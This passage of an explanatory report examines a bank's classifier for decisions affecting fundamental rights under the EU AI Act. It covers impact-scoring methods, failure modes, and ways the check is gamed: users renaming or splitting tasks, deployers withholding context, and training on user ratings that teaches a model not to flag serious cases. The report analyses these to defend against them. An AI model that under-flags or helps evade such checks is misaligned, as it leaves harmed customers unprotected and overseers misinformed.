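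According to the summary in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability of harm, the number of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to repair it. An earlier version of the method, in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), groups the first two factors under likelihood and the last two under severity, and counts the vulnerability of the people affected as part of how bad the harm is.

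The assessor does not convert the levels to numbers or average them across rights, because good results could then hide a bad one. If a system were scored on eight rights from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, and got a 1 on seven of them and a 4 on discrimination, its average would be about 1.4, which looks safe. For the bank, harm to customers' use of their property might be likely but quick to repair. Discrimination might be less likely but much more serious if the software freezes foreign customers' accounts more often than other customers'.

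*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, a proposal by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and universities, scores the impact on each right numerically by severity and probability. The scores make it easier to compare two versions of a system, but they can also create false equivalences. For example, if someone multiplies the two scores, a rare disaster can come out equal to a frequent nuisance.

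The four levels fit Article 22 imperfectly, because the rating depends partly on how many people a system can reach, while the law protects even a single driver or customer whom a decision seriously affects. The levels also can't replace the threshold, because "medium" is not a probability. They could help the bank decide how heavily to weigh a missed case, though, since that should depend mostly on how grave the harm is and how hard it is to repair.

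### How an honest design still fails

Missing context is likely to be the most common failure, because five of the seven questions depend mainly on information outside the text. The bank can supply more of its records, but there are some facts it can't obtain. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner might open an account he doesn't know about. The bank's records show only a new account with €300 in it and no rent payments or wages, so the model rates a freeze as trivial, even though that may be the only money she has for a hotel that night.

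More data would not reliably solve this, and a bank that tried to identify such customers in advance would have to profile people in ways many would object to. The customer can explain her situation to the bank herself if it notifies her immediately and someone answers the phone at night. This helps only if she can safely receive the notice and is in a state to call.

Small risks that add up over many decisions need a different remedy. If the bank's software holds individual transfers for a day instead of freezing the account, each hold might have a 0.5% chance of a serious effect, well under the threshold. If the chances are independent, the combined chance is just under 2% for four holds and about 2.5% for five. A counter could therefore flag the fifth hold on the same customer within a month. It would miss the accumulated risk if the holds came from separate systems, such as one for cards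 and one for transfers, that didn't share a customer number.

A correct label can also go out of date. The fraud team may create a warning to pause one transfer, and a year later the mortgage team may start using it to refuse loans. The warning itself hasn't changed, but a harmless output has become something like a SCHUFA score. The AI Act requires certain deployers of listed high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, they must update the assessment if they consider that something in it has changed. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 and depends on the deployer noticing the change. Software can catch some changes by storing the permitted uses with each warning and running the classifier again when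 a new team asks for the warning, but it will miss uses that begin after an employee has copied the warnings into a spreadsheet.

The remaining failure is that reviewers miss serious cases the classifier has flagged. In the base-rate example, reviewing 575 flags at ten minutes each takes 96 hours. If the bank provides only 40 hours, reviewers have about four minutes per flag and may recognise only half of the 80 serious cases. The bank might respond to the missed cases by lowering the threshold, so that the classifier flags 95 serious cases and raises 2,000 false alarms. Reviewers would then have just over a minute per flag. If they recognise 30% of the serious cases at that speed, fewer than 30 people get help, compared with 40 before.

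The formula doesn't account for this because it fixes the cost of a false alarm at €6. When reviewers have no spare time, each false alarm also takes time from a genuine case, so the true cost is higher. The bank can limit the damage by ranking flags by probability and using a cheaper safeguard for the rest. An automatic notice that costs €0.30 and prevents half of the €300 of harm is worth sending whenever the probability that a request is serious exceeds 0.30/150, or 0.2%. Of the 9,425 requests the classifier didn't flag, 20 were serious, which is slightly more than 0.2%. On these figures, the bank should send everybody a notice and have its reviewers check only the flagged requests.

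### Gaming the classifier

#### Users who rename or split a task

A user who finds the check annoying may learn to describe the task differently. A bank employee might set a customer's spending limit to €0 instead of freezing the account, and a landlord might ask an assistant to "tidy" a list of applicants instead of ranking it. Wording does influence such systems. The activation probes discussed earlier changed their labels when a single word changed, and Yao and colleagues cite research in which presenting the same content differently reversed the verdicts of language models acting as safety judges.

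The bank can make renaming less useful by classifying actions by their effect instead of their name. Its software can compare what the customer can do before and after an action, so a limit of €0 looks the same as a freeze. A limit of €5 would look slightly better but be nearly as bad, so the comparison still requires a judgement about seriousness. It also works only where software can measure the change, which it can't do when an assistant gives the landlord a reordered list.

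Splitting a decision into several requests is harder to detect. The landlord could ask for a summary of each application, then a list of those with payslips, then five polite refusals, and none of these requests on its own looks like choosing a tenant. A classifier that reads the whole conversation has a fair chance of recognising the sequence. But the landlord can also make each request in a new conversation or with another company's assistant, and tracking users closely enough to prevent this would create a privacy problem. Many people also split tasks for ordinary reasons, so a split is poor evidence of bad intent.

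#### Deployers who withhold context

A deployer can influence five of the seven answers by what it tells the model. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released free software that guides organisations through a four-level rights assessment. The authority warns that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization", according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). The bank's classifier also depends on what the bank tells it, and the bank saves money if the answers make its decisions look ordinary.

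If the bank leaves the question about human involvement blank, the classifier should treat the answer as "none", much as the Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's clients relied on its scores. This removes the reward for leaving the question blank, but not for answering falsely. Asking for figures instead of a yes or no makes lying harder, since a regulator can compare "reviewers reversed 212 of 4,000 freezes" with the bank's logs. But the regulator cannot check every deployer. If it audits 5% of them each year, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what a deployer saves by lying, or lying will still pay on average.

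Avoidance can also happen before the classifier runs. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, warns that the AI Act's filter for high-risk systems could become a loophole unless authorities apply it narrowly and monitor its use. A form with fixed questions has a related weakness, because a deployer can see which answers to give. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil-society law centre ECNL and the Danish human rights institute, calls the temptation to reduce these assessments to a checklist "inherently dangerous". Mantelero also warns that an automated questionnaire can miss the context. The seven questions are open to the same criticism, so an assessor should be able to add facts the questions don't cover.

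#### Training that rewards not flagging

A model can learn not to flag decisions with legal or serious personal effects without any intent to deceive. Users see every false alarm as an interruption and may rate the answer poorly, while the person harmed by a missed case is usually outside the conversation and can't rate it. A company that trains its model on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally teach it not to flag them.

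The evidence for this is indirect. Demir suggests that text-generating models pick wrong holdings partly because training and grading reward an answer over an admission of uncertainty. That research concerns legal citations, and none of these studies measured whether training on ratings makes a model flag fewer serious decisions. But grading by ordinary accuracy would favour a model that never flags anything. In the base-rate example, that model would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the classifier.

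Grading the models by cost corrects their ranking, because the classifier costs 1,475 units and the model that never flags costs 4,900. Developers can also reward a model for giving accurate probabilities, as the makers of some decision models do. Both methods require someone to find out which decisions were serious, including any the model did not flag. If the bank relies only on complaints, it will record everyone who suffered without complaining as an ordinary case, and training on those records will make the model more confident that similar cases are ordinary.

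Checking a random sample of unflagged decisions would avoid this bias, but serious cases are rare among them. A sample of 500 from the 9,425 unflagged requests would contain about one of the 20 serious cases, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. The bank could sample more heavily just below the threshold, where it should find more serious cases. It would then learn very little about customers whose cases the model scores far below the threshold, such as the woman with €300 in a new account.
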